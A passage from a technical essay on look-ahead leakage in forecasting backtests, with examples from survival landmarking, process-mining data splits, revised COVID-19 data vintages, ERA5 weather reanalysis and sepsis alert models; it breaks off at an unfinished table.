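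Stacking the snapshots lets the model use data from early landmarks to improve forecasts at late ones, but the analyst must decide how the forecast may change with *s*. One stacked model let the baseline hazard vary with *s* only along a simple curve, and it overestimated the average chance of pregnancy at the first landmark by 6.9 percentage points. A second shared the effects of age and time spent trying across landmarks but estimated the baseline separately at each one, and it was about as accurate on average as the separate models. That looks like the safer starting point for a court model too, since it fits the baseline to the data at each landmark without estimating every effect from the scarce late cases alone.

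Van Eekelen and colleagues also tried a model that does without landmarks. It assumes that couples differ in their chance of conceiving per cycle, with average *μ* and spread *θ*, and that the average among those still trying after *s* failed cycles is

*μₛ* = *μ* / (1 + *sθ*).

If *μ* is 0.20 and *θ* is 0.15, the average chance per cycle drops to 0.08 after ten failed cycles. In the main simulation, the simplest version of this model had a typical error of 1.55 percentage points in the average forecast after 26 cycles, compared with 2.43 for separate landmark models. Its error was smaller because it is fitted to all the couples at once. But it accepts only inputs from the start of the case, so a court forecaster would have to leave out the related ruling and the order for further briefs, which are the reasons for re-running the forecast.

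### Strict and relaxed landmarking

To forecast a patient's future from time *s*, many medical studies cut that patient's record at *s* but train the model on other patients' complete records. Gomon, Putter and colleagues call this *relaxed* landmarking in *Dynamic prediction of survival using multivariate functional principal component analysis* (2024). In *strict* landmarking, the analyst also cuts the training records at *s* and drops training patients whose event came before *s*.

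Relaxed landmarking resembles the Supreme Court model of Katz and colleagues in live use, and like that model, it need not involve look-ahead leakage. Its weakness is that the model learns from full histories, including those of people who had the event early, but must then make predictions for people who have reached time *s* and whose records stop there.

To measure the damage, Gomon and colleagues simulated 1,600 people with three health indicators, measured every three months for up to 15 years. They made forecasts at years 3, 6 and 9. About half the people had had the event by year 6, and most had by year 9. Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew each person's true probability of the event and could compare the forecasts with it.

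Strict landmarking came closest to the true probabilities at all three landmarks when the rest of the model was correct. Its advantage was small at year 3, and in one scenario the relaxed version did slightly better over short horizons at years 3 and 6. At later landmarks the strict version was much more accurate, although it had much less training data. By then, most people in the relaxed training set had already had the event and no longer resembled those who needed a forecast.

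The simulation's design influenced the comparison. Gomon and colleagues made risk depend on the indicators' current values, and they note that relaxed landmarking would have had the advantage if risk had depended on features of the whole trajectory. They consider dependence on current values more realistic.

Their results on real data were similar. They forecast dementia in about 1,600 people from a long-running Alzheimer's study, using 21 repeated measurements and landmarks between 3.5 and 5 years. The strict models had better Brier scores and AUROCs than the relaxed ones, whose accuracy dropped sharply just after the landmark.

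Strict landmarking can leave too little data to fit a model. Participants missed so many visits that a typical measurement had only 13% of its possible values, and the researchers could not fit the strict model with all 21 measurements for forecasts made before year 3.5. As a compromise in such cases, they suggest training a year-2 forecast on the first 3.5 years of each history. A court forecaster has less need of this compromise because filings and orders are dated, so the forecaster knows which ones were absent on day 30.

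### Partial histories of business processes

Companies face the same task with loan applications and insurance claims. Their software logs each step of a case with a time stamp, and researchers in *predictive process monitoring* use these logs to forecast how a running case will continue or end. They turn every finished case into *prefixes*, which are the partial histories up to each event. A case with the events A, B and C yields A, A–B and A–B–C. *Survey and cross-benchmark comparison of remaining time prediction methods* (Verenich, Dumas and colleagues, 2018) leaves out the last prefix because by then there is nothing to predict.

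A prefix is a snapshot taken after an event, whereas landmarking takes snapshots at fixed times. The difference matters when the time since the last event is informative. In the hypothetical case, the parties finish their further briefs on day 95 and nothing public happens until the decision on day 170. A table of prefixes has no row for day 120 or day 150, so it gives the model no examples from within a long silence. Fixed times are better for a forecast that someone re-runs on a schedule.

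### Long cases supply more rows

In the 100-case example, a case supplies one snapshot if it ends on day 60, two if it ends on day 120, and three if it ends on day 200. The slowest 30 cases therefore supply 90 of the 200 rows. Verenich and colleagues warn that a single model fitted to all prefixes is biased towards the longer cases, and partly for that reason they use at most the first 20 events of each case.

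Giving each case the same total weight, so that each row of a three-row case counts one third, brings the leak back. The number of rows depends on the case's final duration, so the weights would include information that nobody had on day 30. In the day-30 rows, the fast cases would count fully, the middle group half and the slow group a third. The weighted share of unanimous decisions would then be 34 out of 60, or 57%, instead of the correct 46%.

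All cases pending on the same snapshot date should have equal weight. To give the three dates equal influence, an analyst can divide each row's weight by the number of cases pending on its date (100, 70 or 30). This count uses no later information, because a forecaster could have made it at the time.

Giving each case equal weight does less harm when the weights are used to summarize existing forecasts. *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017) measures how much a forecast changes from one event to the next. It averages the changes within each case before averaging across cases, so that long cases do not dominate. The measure does not use the outcome, and the weights do not affect the model.

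### Keeping related rows together

The three rows of the hypothetical case share an outcome and most of their inputs. If the day-30 row is in the training set and the day-60 row is in the test set, a flexible model can memorize the outcome from the first and reproduce it for the second. All snapshots of a case therefore belong on the same side of the split, as do all nine votes in a table with one row per justice.

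It is easy to choose the wrong unit for this grouping. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) forecasts how long lines of code survive before a programmer removes them. The researchers first split the lines by file, and a model predicting removal within ninety days reached an AUROC of 0.92, which they did not believe. Programmers save changes in batches called commits, and lines from one commit tend to survive or be removed together even when they are in different files.

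They then compared several splits using concordance, which extends AUROC to the order in which events happen. Concordance was 0.83 when they split by file, about 0.75 when they split by commit, and 0.72 when they trained on earlier lines and tested on later ones. Court data have similar clusters, such as appeals that raise the same question and that the Court decides together.

Snapshots of a court case need this grouping because they all have the same outcome, but not every snapshot table needs it. *Predictive Query Language* (2026), which describes a language for making forecasts from company databases, splits by date, so the same customer can appear in the training set in March and in the test set in June. Each row there has its own outcome, such as whether the customer buys something in the following month, and the dates are usually far enough apart that these periods do not overlap.

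Different cases can also begin with the same steps. Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*, split five widely used event logs by case and found that more than 80% of the test prefixes also occurred in the training set, with the same activities in the same order. In two of the logs, the share was close to 100%. Simply picking the most common next step worked about as well there as a neural network.

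Abb and colleagues call this overlap "example leakage", but it is not look-ahead leakage. An office that handles thousands of routine requests has seen the same history before, and a forecaster may use that experience. Because of the overlap, though, a high score on these logs is weak evidence of how well a model would handle an unfamiliar case.

### Cases that straddle the split date

Splitting cases by date leaves some that span the cutoff. For example, if the training period ends on January 1, the Court may have heard a case in November that it will decide in February. Researchers in process monitoring have treated such cases in at least three ways.

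Teinemaa and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring*, sort cases by start date, train on the first 80% and test on the rest. If the test period began on January 1, a case that opened in November and was decided in February would go into the training set with its events after January 1 removed. But if the case kept its outcome label, a model trained in January would still learn from the February decision.

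Verenich and colleagues also sort cases by starting date. They say that a case straddling the two periods should, strictly speaking, be in neither set, but they let the periods overlap to avoid losing too many cases.

*How Will My Business Process Unfold?* (Ali, Dumas and Milani, 2025) trains only on cases that ended before the cutoff and puts those still running into the test set. This fits the formal rule best, because on January 1 the November case has no outcome to learn from. It also resembles live use, where running cases are the ones that need a forecast. The test should score only forecasts made after January 1, since a day-30 forecast for the November case would predate the model.

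Dropping cases that straddle the split date from both sets prevents leakage into the training data but distorts the test set. De Weerdt (2023), in a keynote talk on process monitoring, points out that the number of running cases and their average length then no longer match reality. For example, an input that counts other open cases would be too low just after the split date, because the test set omits older cases that were still open.

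These choices make published results hard to compare. Weytjens and De Weerdt complained in *Creating Unbiased Public Benchmark Datasets with Data Leakage Prevention* (2021) that researchers split the data in different ways and do not always document how. *Towards Reproducibility in Predictive Process Mining* (2025) still counted data splitting and leakage among the problems that make the field's results unreliable.

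Supreme Court forecasters can avoid most of the difficulty by splitting their data at the break between terms, as Katz and colleagues do. This works because few argued cases are still pending in July, while dozens may be pending in January.

A case still open when the dataset ends has no known outcome. Verenich and colleagues remove such cases, and *Predictive Query Language* ignores any row whose outcome it cannot compute. A hazard model can use part of the information, because a case still pending on day 90 counts as 90 days without a decision. A classifier of unanimous and divided decisions cannot use open cases this way. Dropping them over-represents quick decisions among the most recent cases, which matters most to a forecaster who re-estimates the model in the middle of a term.

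## What if the value on file is not the value that was known at the time?

If the value on file differs from the value known at the time, the backtest has a leak, even if every date in it is correct. A value for the right day can still contain later information if someone corrected it afterwards or calculated it partly from later observations. An analyst can build an accurate snapshot only by finding out which value was available for each input at the forecast time.

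### Looking up a value as of a past date

The surest protection against revisions is to keep every version of the data. The Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University has done this for more than 170 measures of the pandemic in the United States in COVIDcast, a public database it opened in April 2020. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes the two dates on every record. The *time value* is the day the tests, doctor's visits or deaths happened, and the *issue date* is the day Delphi published the figure. When a figure changes, the database keeps the old record and adds a new one with the same time value and a later issue date. Most sources keep no such history, including most web pages that are edited after publication.

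To recreate what a forecaster saw on day *a*, the analyst looks up

*v*(*d*, *a*) = the value for day *d* with the latest issue date up to and including *a*.

Suppose the database holds these invented figures for the share of doctor's visits that involve COVID-like symptoms:

| Day described | Issued June 5 | Issued June 12 | Issued July 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| June 8 | none yet | 4.4% | 5.6% |

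As of June 10, the forecaster had a share of 4.0% for June 1 and no figure for June 8. As of June 12, the shares for those days were 4.6% and 4.4%, so the illness seemed to be receding slightly. An analyst who downloads today's file and deletes every day after June 12 gets 5.0% and 5.6%, a clear rise. Both figures pass the date filter because they describe days before June 12, but nobody had either until July.

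The apparent fall on June 12 comes from comparing a figure that has had a week of corrections with one that has had none. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* that the latest part of an epidemic series often seems to decline because reports are still arriving. A forecaster in June faced that false decline, so an accurate backtest must include it.

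An as-of lookup also accounts for publication delays. Mellor and colleagues give the example of an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of the series it helps to predict but takes one week to reach the analyst. It gives one week of warning in practice, although a study of the finished data would find two.

The easiest mistake with COVIDcast is to forget to specify an as-of date. The database returns the most recent version of the data by default, which suits most users but gives a backtest the wrong values.

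### How much the figures change

According to Reinhart and colleagues, the median gap between the first and final figures for insurance claims is more than 10%, and the estimates typically take about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values.

The first figure can be too high or too low. In June 2020, early figures from one set of claims overstated COVID-like illness in Arizona and understated it in New York. New claims can move a share up or down because they add to both the numerator and the denominator, often at different speeds.

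Official counts of cases and deaths change less predictably. On July 16, 2020, San Antonio reported 4,810 cases that reporting problems had held back over the previous two weeks. A forecaster working on July 10 therefore had counts that were too low, and the July 16 data showed a spike that had not happened that day. The Johns Hopkins University team that compiled US case counts often tried to move such backlogs to the days where they belonged. Spreading San Antonio's backlog evenly over 14 days would add about 344 cases a day. The corrected series would describe the outbreak more accurately, but it was not available to forecasters in early July.

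### Do extra indicators help forecasters who have only the data of the day?

In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) used Delphi's stored versions to test five indicators. Three came from insurance claims, one from a survey that asked Facebook users about illness among people they knew locally, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

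Their basic model predicts a region's case rate from its current rate and its rates 7 and 14 days earlier. Each competing model adds one indicator's values at the same three times. For every day from June 9 to December 31, 2020, the researchers retrieved the data as it stood that day and fitted the models to the latest 21 days from 306 hospital regions, which gave 6,426 training rows. They forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead. They separately predicted *hotspots*, regions where cases would rise by at least 25% in a week.

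All five indicators generally improved the forecasts in both tasks, but the gains were modest and shrank at longer horizons. The best models' errors were only about 20% smaller than those of a forecast that cases would stay flat, and only about 10% smaller at the longest horizons. To check whether any additional column would have helped, McDonald and colleagues replaced the indicators with random noise, and the improvement essentially disappeared.

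They then repeated the experiment with finalised data. Measured accuracy improved by up to 10%, and the ranking of the models changed. Two of the claims indicators measure the share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms, using claims from different companies. On finalised data, they forecast case rates about equally well. On the data forecasters had at the time, one was among the best indicators and the other did no better than the basic model, apparently because its early figures were too unstable. A health agency that compared the two suppliers on finalised data could easily have chosen the wrong one.

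The Google indicator was not tested in the same way. McDonald and colleagues used the finished values with no delay, although Google began publishing them only in early September 2020 and they arrived at least a week late for the rest of the year. The researchers reasoned that Google had no cause to revise the values and could in principle publish them faster. Their result therefore shows what a prompt version of the indicator could add, not what a forecaster in 2020 would have gained. This difference matters because the Google model was the only one that beat the basic model on average while cases were rising, when health officials most need a warning.

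### When nobody kept the old versions

Economists faced this problem long before the pandemic. In 1991, Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested the US composite index of leading indicators as a predictor of industrial production, using only the figures available at each date. The index forecast much worse than it had in studies that used revised data. Its compilers had also changed its components over the years, knowing which ones had anticipated past recessions. In 2001, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark published a dataset of vintages for the main US economic series, so that other researchers could run such tests without searching through old publications.

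Sometimes an analyst can rebuild the missing vintages. Kaufmann (2023), in *Covid-19 outbreak and beyond*, forecast Swiss GDP from the number of short-time workers, who are partly compensated for the pay they lose when their employers cut their hours. An official archive held the old versions of GDP, but nobody had kept those of the worker counts. Kaufmann reconstructed them from the number of workers whose payments the authorities had settled one to seven months after each month of short-time work.

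With the data reconstructed for the end of April 2020, the model forecast that GDP would fall by 2.4% that year, the same figure the Swiss statistics office published in August 2021. But an outside forecaster could not have made this forecast in April 2020, because the official worker counts appear about three months late and there was no count of settled payments for March yet. Kaufmann's real forecast from that spring used the number of workers registered in advance for short-time work and predicted a fall of 4.1%. The advance registrations for March covered 1.6 million workers, of whom only about 985,000 eventually received compensation.

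The reconstruction leaves out payments that the authorities settled later, so it is better than the final series. But it dates each figure by when the payments were settled, and a forecaster needs to know when the figure was published.

Analysts who don't have the values known at the time can at least imitate the delay. Mellor and colleagues cite a wastewater study in which researchers dropped the latest four days of measurements to allow for laboratory processing. This excludes values that had not yet arrived, but later corrections to the remaining values stay in the data.

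Outcomes are also revised. Swiss growth for 2020 was −3.0% in the March 2021 data but −2.5% by that September. The government's economists had forecast −3.3% in December 2020, so their error was 0.3 percentage points by the first figure and 0.8 by the second. Scoring against the later figure is not look-ahead leakage, because it does not change what went into the forecast. It can still change which of two forecasters looks better, so an analyst should choose which version to score against before seeing the scores.

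### Should a model learn from first releases or final values?

A live forecaster may train on final values once they are public, but the input to today's forecast is always a recent figure that nobody has corrected yet.

Suppose the first release of an indicator is always 80% of its final value, and next week's hospital admissions are always ten times the final value. A model trained on final values learns to multiply by 10. Given a first release of 4, it predicts 40 admissions, but the final value will be 5, so there will be 50 admissions. If the model is trained on first releases instead, it learns to multiply by 12.5 and correctly predicts 50.

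Reinhart and colleagues accordingly advise training a forecasting model on the initial versions of past data, which follows the same logic as landmarking.

McDonald and colleagues only partly followed this advice. For a forecast on September 28, they trained on the whole file as it stood that day, so no future data leaked in. But every training row needs an outcome at least a week after its inputs, so the training inputs had already had a week or more of corrections, while the inputs to the live forecast had not. This mismatch may partly explain why the claims indicator with unstable early figures performed poorly.

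Training on first releases works only while the pattern of revisions stays the same. If the agency in the example starts reporting faster, and its first release contains 95% of the final value, the model receives 4.75 and predicts 59 admissions instead of 50.

Another approach is to forecast the revision and feed the corrected value into the model. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Delphi. For each new figure, the system estimates a range for the value that will be on file a fixed number of days after the event. It uses the recent level of the series, the day of the week, and how much the figures for the previous day and the previous week have changed since their first release.

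The system has to avoid look-ahead leakage too. With a target of 60 days, it can train only on events at least 60 days old, because newer ones have no target value yet. Tang and colleagues would have liked a later target, since claims for August 1, 2021 took more than 180 days to settle in most states. But a model with a 180-day target would learn only from behaviour at least half a year old. They chose 60 days for claims, 45 for antigen tests and 14 for cases in Massachusetts.

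For the share of insurance claims that involved COVID-19, the first release differed from the 60-day value by about 57% on average. The system reduced the error to about 17% when it trained on 180 days of data, and to 15% with a year. For the share of positive antigen tests, the error fell from 14% to 7% with 180 days and 6% with a year. Accuracy dropped during the Omicron wave in the winter of 2021–22. The volume of infections changed how quickly reports came in, while the system was still applying what it had learned at least two months earlier.

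These figures measure how close the corrected inputs came to the later values, not how much the corrections would improve a forecast of future cases, although McDonald and colleagues expected them to help. The method is most promising for claims, which fill up in a fairly regular way. It can do little about a backlog like San Antonio's, because nothing in the data indicated its size until it appeared. Where an archive of first releases exists, training on them seems the best starting point, because it needs no second model that can fail at the same time as the first.

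### When finalised data are good enough

A study may use finalised data if it states openly that it is testing what would be possible with perfect reporting. In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether case counts improve forecasts of hospital admissions in Massachusetts and California. They made weekly forecasts up to 28 days ahead and gave every model the data as they stood on July 26, 2022. Forecasts dated on a Monday even used that Monday's counts, although the data available at the time would have ended one to three days earlier.

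Despite this help, the case counts did not consistently improve the forecasts. Models that used cases counted by the date of the public report did about as well as models that used only past admissions. Models that used cases counted by the date of the test were more accurate in many weeks but failed badly near the peak of the Omicron wave. On January 3, 2022, the test-date model for Massachusetts forecast 1,559 admissions for January 31. The other two models forecast about 440, and the true number was 198.

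Reich and colleagues argue that if cases do not help even when the data are perfect, they will help even less in real time. Look-ahead leakage usually makes a positive result doubtful, but here it strengthens a negative one, because cases did not help even when the forecast used values that were not known at the time.

The argument is incomplete, because the finalised data also improved the comparison model, which used past admissions. If an agency revises its admissions data heavily but receives an indicator promptly and rarely revises it, the indicator could be more useful in real time than in an idealised test, because it would make up for the poor quality of the admissions data. The COVIDcast survey roughly fits this description, with a two-day delay and few revisions. Test-date cases are revised more than the other series in the study, so the conclusion of Reich and colleagues holds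 for them. It is less certain for report-date cases.

A positive result from the same design would have shown only that case counts might be useful. Mellor and colleagues call the lead time from finalised data a "best case", and a health agency would still need to find out how much of it remains in real time.

### Weather records that include the next nine hours

A value can also contain later information when it is first published. The clearest example is ERA5, a *reanalysis* from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining a weather model with old observations. ERA5 maps the atmosphere for each hour, including places where nobody took measurements, and researchers use it to train and test most machine-learning weather models.

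To estimate the atmosphere at one moment, ERA5 uses observations from a 12-hour period around it, called the *assimilation window*. There are two windows a day, and several nominal times share each one:

| Nominal time of the map (UTC) | Observations used | Hours of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 21:00 the day before to 09:00 | 9 |
| 06:00 | 21:00 the day before to 09:00 | 3 |
| 12:00 | 09:00 to 21:00 | 9 |
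| 18:00 | 09:00 to 21:00 | 3 |

A model that starts from the map for 00:00 therefore has indirect access to observations from as late as 09:00. If it forecasts the weather at 12:00, the nominal lead time is 12 hours, but the latest observations are from only 3 hours before the forecast time. For a 12-hour forecast from the map for 06:00, which predicts the weather at 18:00, they are from 9 hours before.

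Some look-ahead is legitimate, because forecasters wait for observations before they run a model. HRES, which was ECMWF's main single forecast, uses observations from up to three hours after its nominal start, and ECMWF begins to send out the results of the 00:00 run at about 05:45. A user at 05:45 could therefore have had a forecast that included observations from 03:00, but not one that included observations from 09:00. As with Alfalah's electricity data, the nominal start does not show when the information became available.

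Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, accounted for this when they compared a Google DeepMind machine-learning model with HRES. They trained GraphCast on ERA5 and scored only the forecasts that started at 06:00 and 18:00, so that both systems had three hours of look-ahead. They also checked GraphCast's forecasts only against maps for those same two times, which meant scoring it at 12-hour intervals. Otherwise a six-hour forecast from 06:00 would have been scored against a map for 12:00 that contained observations from as late as 21:00.

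The precaution complicated the comparison at longer horizons, because HRES forecasts from 06:00 and 18:00 extend only 3.75 days. Beyond that, the researchers had to compare GraphCast with HRES forecasts that started at 00:00 and 12:00, which they expected to favour HRES slightly. GraphCast still had the smaller error on 90.3% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time that they scored.

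They also measured how much accuracy they had given up. When GraphCast started from the maps with nine hours of look-ahead, its forecasts improved visibly, and the improvement persisted at longer lead times. Errors in the starting map grow as a forecast runs, so a better start can improve the forecast for days, even though six additional hours of observations shorten the gap in a ten-day forecast only from 237 hours to 231.

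Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, found the same with a later model that produces many possible forecasts at once. It consistently did better when started at 00:00 and 12:00 than at 06:00 and 18:00, both in the accuracy of its average forecast and in the quality of its probabilities. They again used only the 06:00 and 18:00 starts for the main comparison, which was with ECMWF's ensemble forecast, ENS. ENS had between three and five hours of look-ahead in the test year, so any remaining advantage favoured ENS. The one exception was sea surface temperature, which ERA5 updates once a day from a longer window, but the researchers did not expect this to matter because it changes so slowly. GenCast scored better than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

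A few hours of extra information can matter. In 2019 Hurricane Dorian passed the Bahamas and then turned north along the US coast. Price and colleagues compared two ENS forecasts that started 12 hours apart, and the later one predicted the turn substantially better. This is only one example, and 12 hours is twice the difference between ERA5's two kinds of map. Still, if a model receives later information and nobody notices, it will look more skilful than it is in the situations where people rely on it.

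These precautions mean that the better scores reported for GraphCast and GenCast do not depend on the longer look-ahead. Readers of any other study that uses ERA5 should check the starting times before accepting a comparison with a live forecasting system, because a model started from the 00:00 map has six more hours of observations than HRES had.

### Smoothing, scaling and filling gaps

An analyst can create the same problem with one line of code. Daily counts are noisy, so many people replace each one with an average over neighbouring days. A *centred* average uses days on both sides, while a *trailing* average uses only the current day and earlier ones. Here are both, over three days, for an outbreak that jumps on day 4:

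| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Centred average | | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| Trailing average | | | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The centred average doubles on day 3, one day before the outbreak grows. A model that also has the raw counts can calculate the day 4 count from it, since 3 × 20 − 10 − 10 = 40. The model would seem to predict the jump perfectly in a backtest, but in live use the centred average for day 3 does not exist until day 4 is over.

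Mellor and colleagues call this "temporal leakage" and say that more sophisticated smoothing methods can have it too, because they also fit a curve through the whole series. The difference between the real-time and retrospective curves may matter most at turning points such as the peak of an epidemic. A trailing average avoids the leak but reacts late. On day 4 of the example it shows 20 cases when there are 40, and longer averages lag further behind. McDonald and colleagues accept this delay and use a seven-day trailing average.

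A forecaster may use a centred average once all the days in it have passed. On day 5, the forecaster can therefore use the three-day average centred on day 3. A smoothed series thus has its own vintages, and this value could be issued at the end of day 4 at the earliest. As with the student records that Lê and colleagues used, for every forecast time the analyst should first cut off the data and then smooth what is left.

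Court data can contain the same fault in a less obvious form. Suppose a database scores how liberal each justice in the hypothetical case is, based on all the votes of that justice's career. The score includes votes from later terms and even the vote in the case itself, but an analyst might add it to the day-30 snapshot because it looks like a fixed trait. A day-30 forecast needs a score calculated only from votes that the Court had published by day 30.

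Scaling raises a similar issue. Analysts often subtract a series' average from each value and divide by its standard deviation so that different inputs have comparable sizes. The outbreak's average is 10 over the first three days, which makes day 3 exactly average, but 22 over all five days, which puts day 3 at 12 below average. Using the five-day average therefore reveals on day 3 that higher numbers are coming. Dividing by the highest value is just as bad, because a scaled value of 0.25 on day 3 reveals that the peak will be four times as high.

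How much damage this does depends on the model. If the analyst scales a whole column by one average and one standard deviation, an ordinary linear regression gives the same forecasts as before, because its coefficients adjust. Scaling each region or patient separately is much more dangerous. The model can learn from other regions that a low scaled value comes before a large rise, and the low value in the test region was calculated using that region's own future data.

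Lam and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating GraphCast's averages and standard deviations from 1979 to 2015 data and testing on 2018 and later. Price and colleagues test on 2019 but define extreme heat, cold and wind by percentiles from 2016 to 2022, which nobody could have calculated in 2019. They use these thresholds to classify events as extreme, not as an input to the forecasts, so the thresholds give the model no information about the weather to come.

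Filling in missing values can also leak future data. If the count for day 3 were missing, an analyst could interpolate between day 2 and day 4 and fill in 25, which again reveals the jump a day early. Carrying forward the 10 from day 2 uses no future data. Mellor and colleagues warn against a larger version of the same mistake, in which researchers interpolate between weekly values to create a daily series. For the Google indicator, which was available in only about a third of the regions on average, McDonald and colleagues filled the gaps with zero. This requires no later data, and it made sense because gaps arose mainly where few people had searched.

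Repairing a reported count can leak later data into a forecast, depending on the forecast's date. Health departments often report no cases at the weekend and catch up afterwards. Reich and colleagues replaced each run of zeros and the next day's count with their average. If a state reports 0 on Saturday, 0 on Sunday and 900 on Monday, each day becomes 300. A forecaster who already has Monday's count may do this. But if the repaired Saturday figure is used in a forecast dated Saturday, the forecast includes a third of the cases that the state didn't report until Monday.

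## What if an input only shows that someone has already acted?

Using an action that is already on record does not cause look-ahead leakage. But if an input only shows that someone has already acted, the forecast may come too late to help that person, because a rise caused by the action cannot have prompted it.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in hospital alerts for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 or 20 minutes as the record grows. The record includes temperature and blood pressure, but also the tests and drugs that doctors order, sometimes because they already suspect sepsis.

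### Available in time, but too late to help

Here is the morning of an imaginary patient:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood |
| 11:20 | The risk score, which uses the order as an input, rises above the alert threshold |
| 11:30 | The doctor orders antibiotics |
| 13:00 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis |

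The alert comes 1 hour and 40 minutes before the patient meets the criteria, but 20 minutes after the doctor's first order.

The 11:20 score doesn't break any rule about dates, because the order was already in the record. It also passes Fonseca's test with two histories, since nothing that happens after 11:20 can change the score.

A score that used the patient's final diagnosis codes would have look-ahead leakage, because hospitals finalise those codes only after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) criticises models that use such codes to predict the outcome of a hospital stay. Live use exposes this leakage because the final codes are not yet available. The blood culture order, by contrast, is available in live use, so a model that relies on it need not become less accurate when the hospital starts using it.

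Medical researchers often call both problems "label leakage". *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that a ban on using future information is too simple for clinical models, and that some leakage in this broad sense is appropriate. This is easier to see when the two problems have separate names, because look-ahead leakage makes a backtest invalid, while a late forecast may be valid even if it is useless to a particular person.

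### The first Epic model

Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model produces a score from 0 to 100, and antibiotics are among its inputs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the scores from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of those stays, or 4.9%. The hospital's system had calculated each score during the stay, so the inputs could not include information from after the calculation.

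The researchers took the highest score in each hospital stay up to a cutoff time, and compared three cutoffs. The earliest was the time of the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how severe an infection is. A score of at least 6, the hospital's own threshold, counted as an alert.

| Scores counted up to | AUROC | Sepsis patients with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
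|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| The moment the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| The first order, if it came before the criteria | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it does not measure forecasting. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the criteria. On scores from before that order, the model did no better than guessing, so the 0.62 does not show even modest forecasting ability.

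Two of the four orders are for tests, so the 84.8% were not necessarily all treated before they met the criteria. A lactate test was the first order in 47% of sepsis cases, and doctors can order one without strongly suspecting sepsis. When the researchers ignored tests and set the limit at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, AUROC was 0.55. That is still poor, but the result clearly depends on which action sets the limit.

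Early forecasts are also harder because the record contains less. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. When they moved the limit, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the fall for Epic's model therefore seems to come from forecasting earlier, and the rest from losing inputs that reveal what doctors suspect.

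The scoring method may also have lowered the results. A patient who meets the criteria after five hours, the median in this study, has about 15 scores by then. A patient without sepsis who stays for 86 hours, the median for that group, has more than 250 scores and therefore many more chances of getting a high one. This could help explain an AUROC below 0.5.

The target can also record a human reaction. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers defined the onset of sepsis as the time the clinician intervened. A model trained on that target learns to predict when doctors will act. It has no examples of sepsis that doctors missed, although an alert would help those patients most.

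### The updated model does better

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 hospital visits, 7,401 of which involved sepsis.

When the researchers used scores from before patients met the criteria, AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. When they moved the cutoff to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, AUROC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, so the large drop that Kamran and colleagues had found almost disappeared.

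The model also gave some warning. Among patients it correctly flagged, the median time from the alert to the sepsis criteria ranged from about 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the systems, and the median time to the doctors' first order ranged from about 1.4 to 7.1 hours. At the system with the shortest warning, a quarter of these patients had about 36 minutes or less before a doctor acted.

These warning times leave out the patients the model missed. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, so the other 40% had no warning. Between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not develop sepsis. A hospital could lengthen the warning by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. Warning time is meaningful only alongside the number of false alarms, because a model that flags everyone on arrival gives the longest possible warning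 but no information about who will develop sepsis.

The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure together with a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never suspected or treated a patient's sepsis, the patient could not count as a case, so a correct alert would count as a false alarm. Because doctors could see the alerts, an alert could also prompt the orders that make a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that sepsis rates did not change after the new model arrived and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the old one.

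### The result depends on the definition

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second difficulty by running the updated model silently. For more than five months in 2024, the Mass General Brigham hospitals calculated scores for 198,494 visits without showing them to doctors. The researchers then judged the same scores by three definitions of sepsis:

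| Definition | Main use | When sepsis begins | AUROC before that time |
|---|---|---|---|
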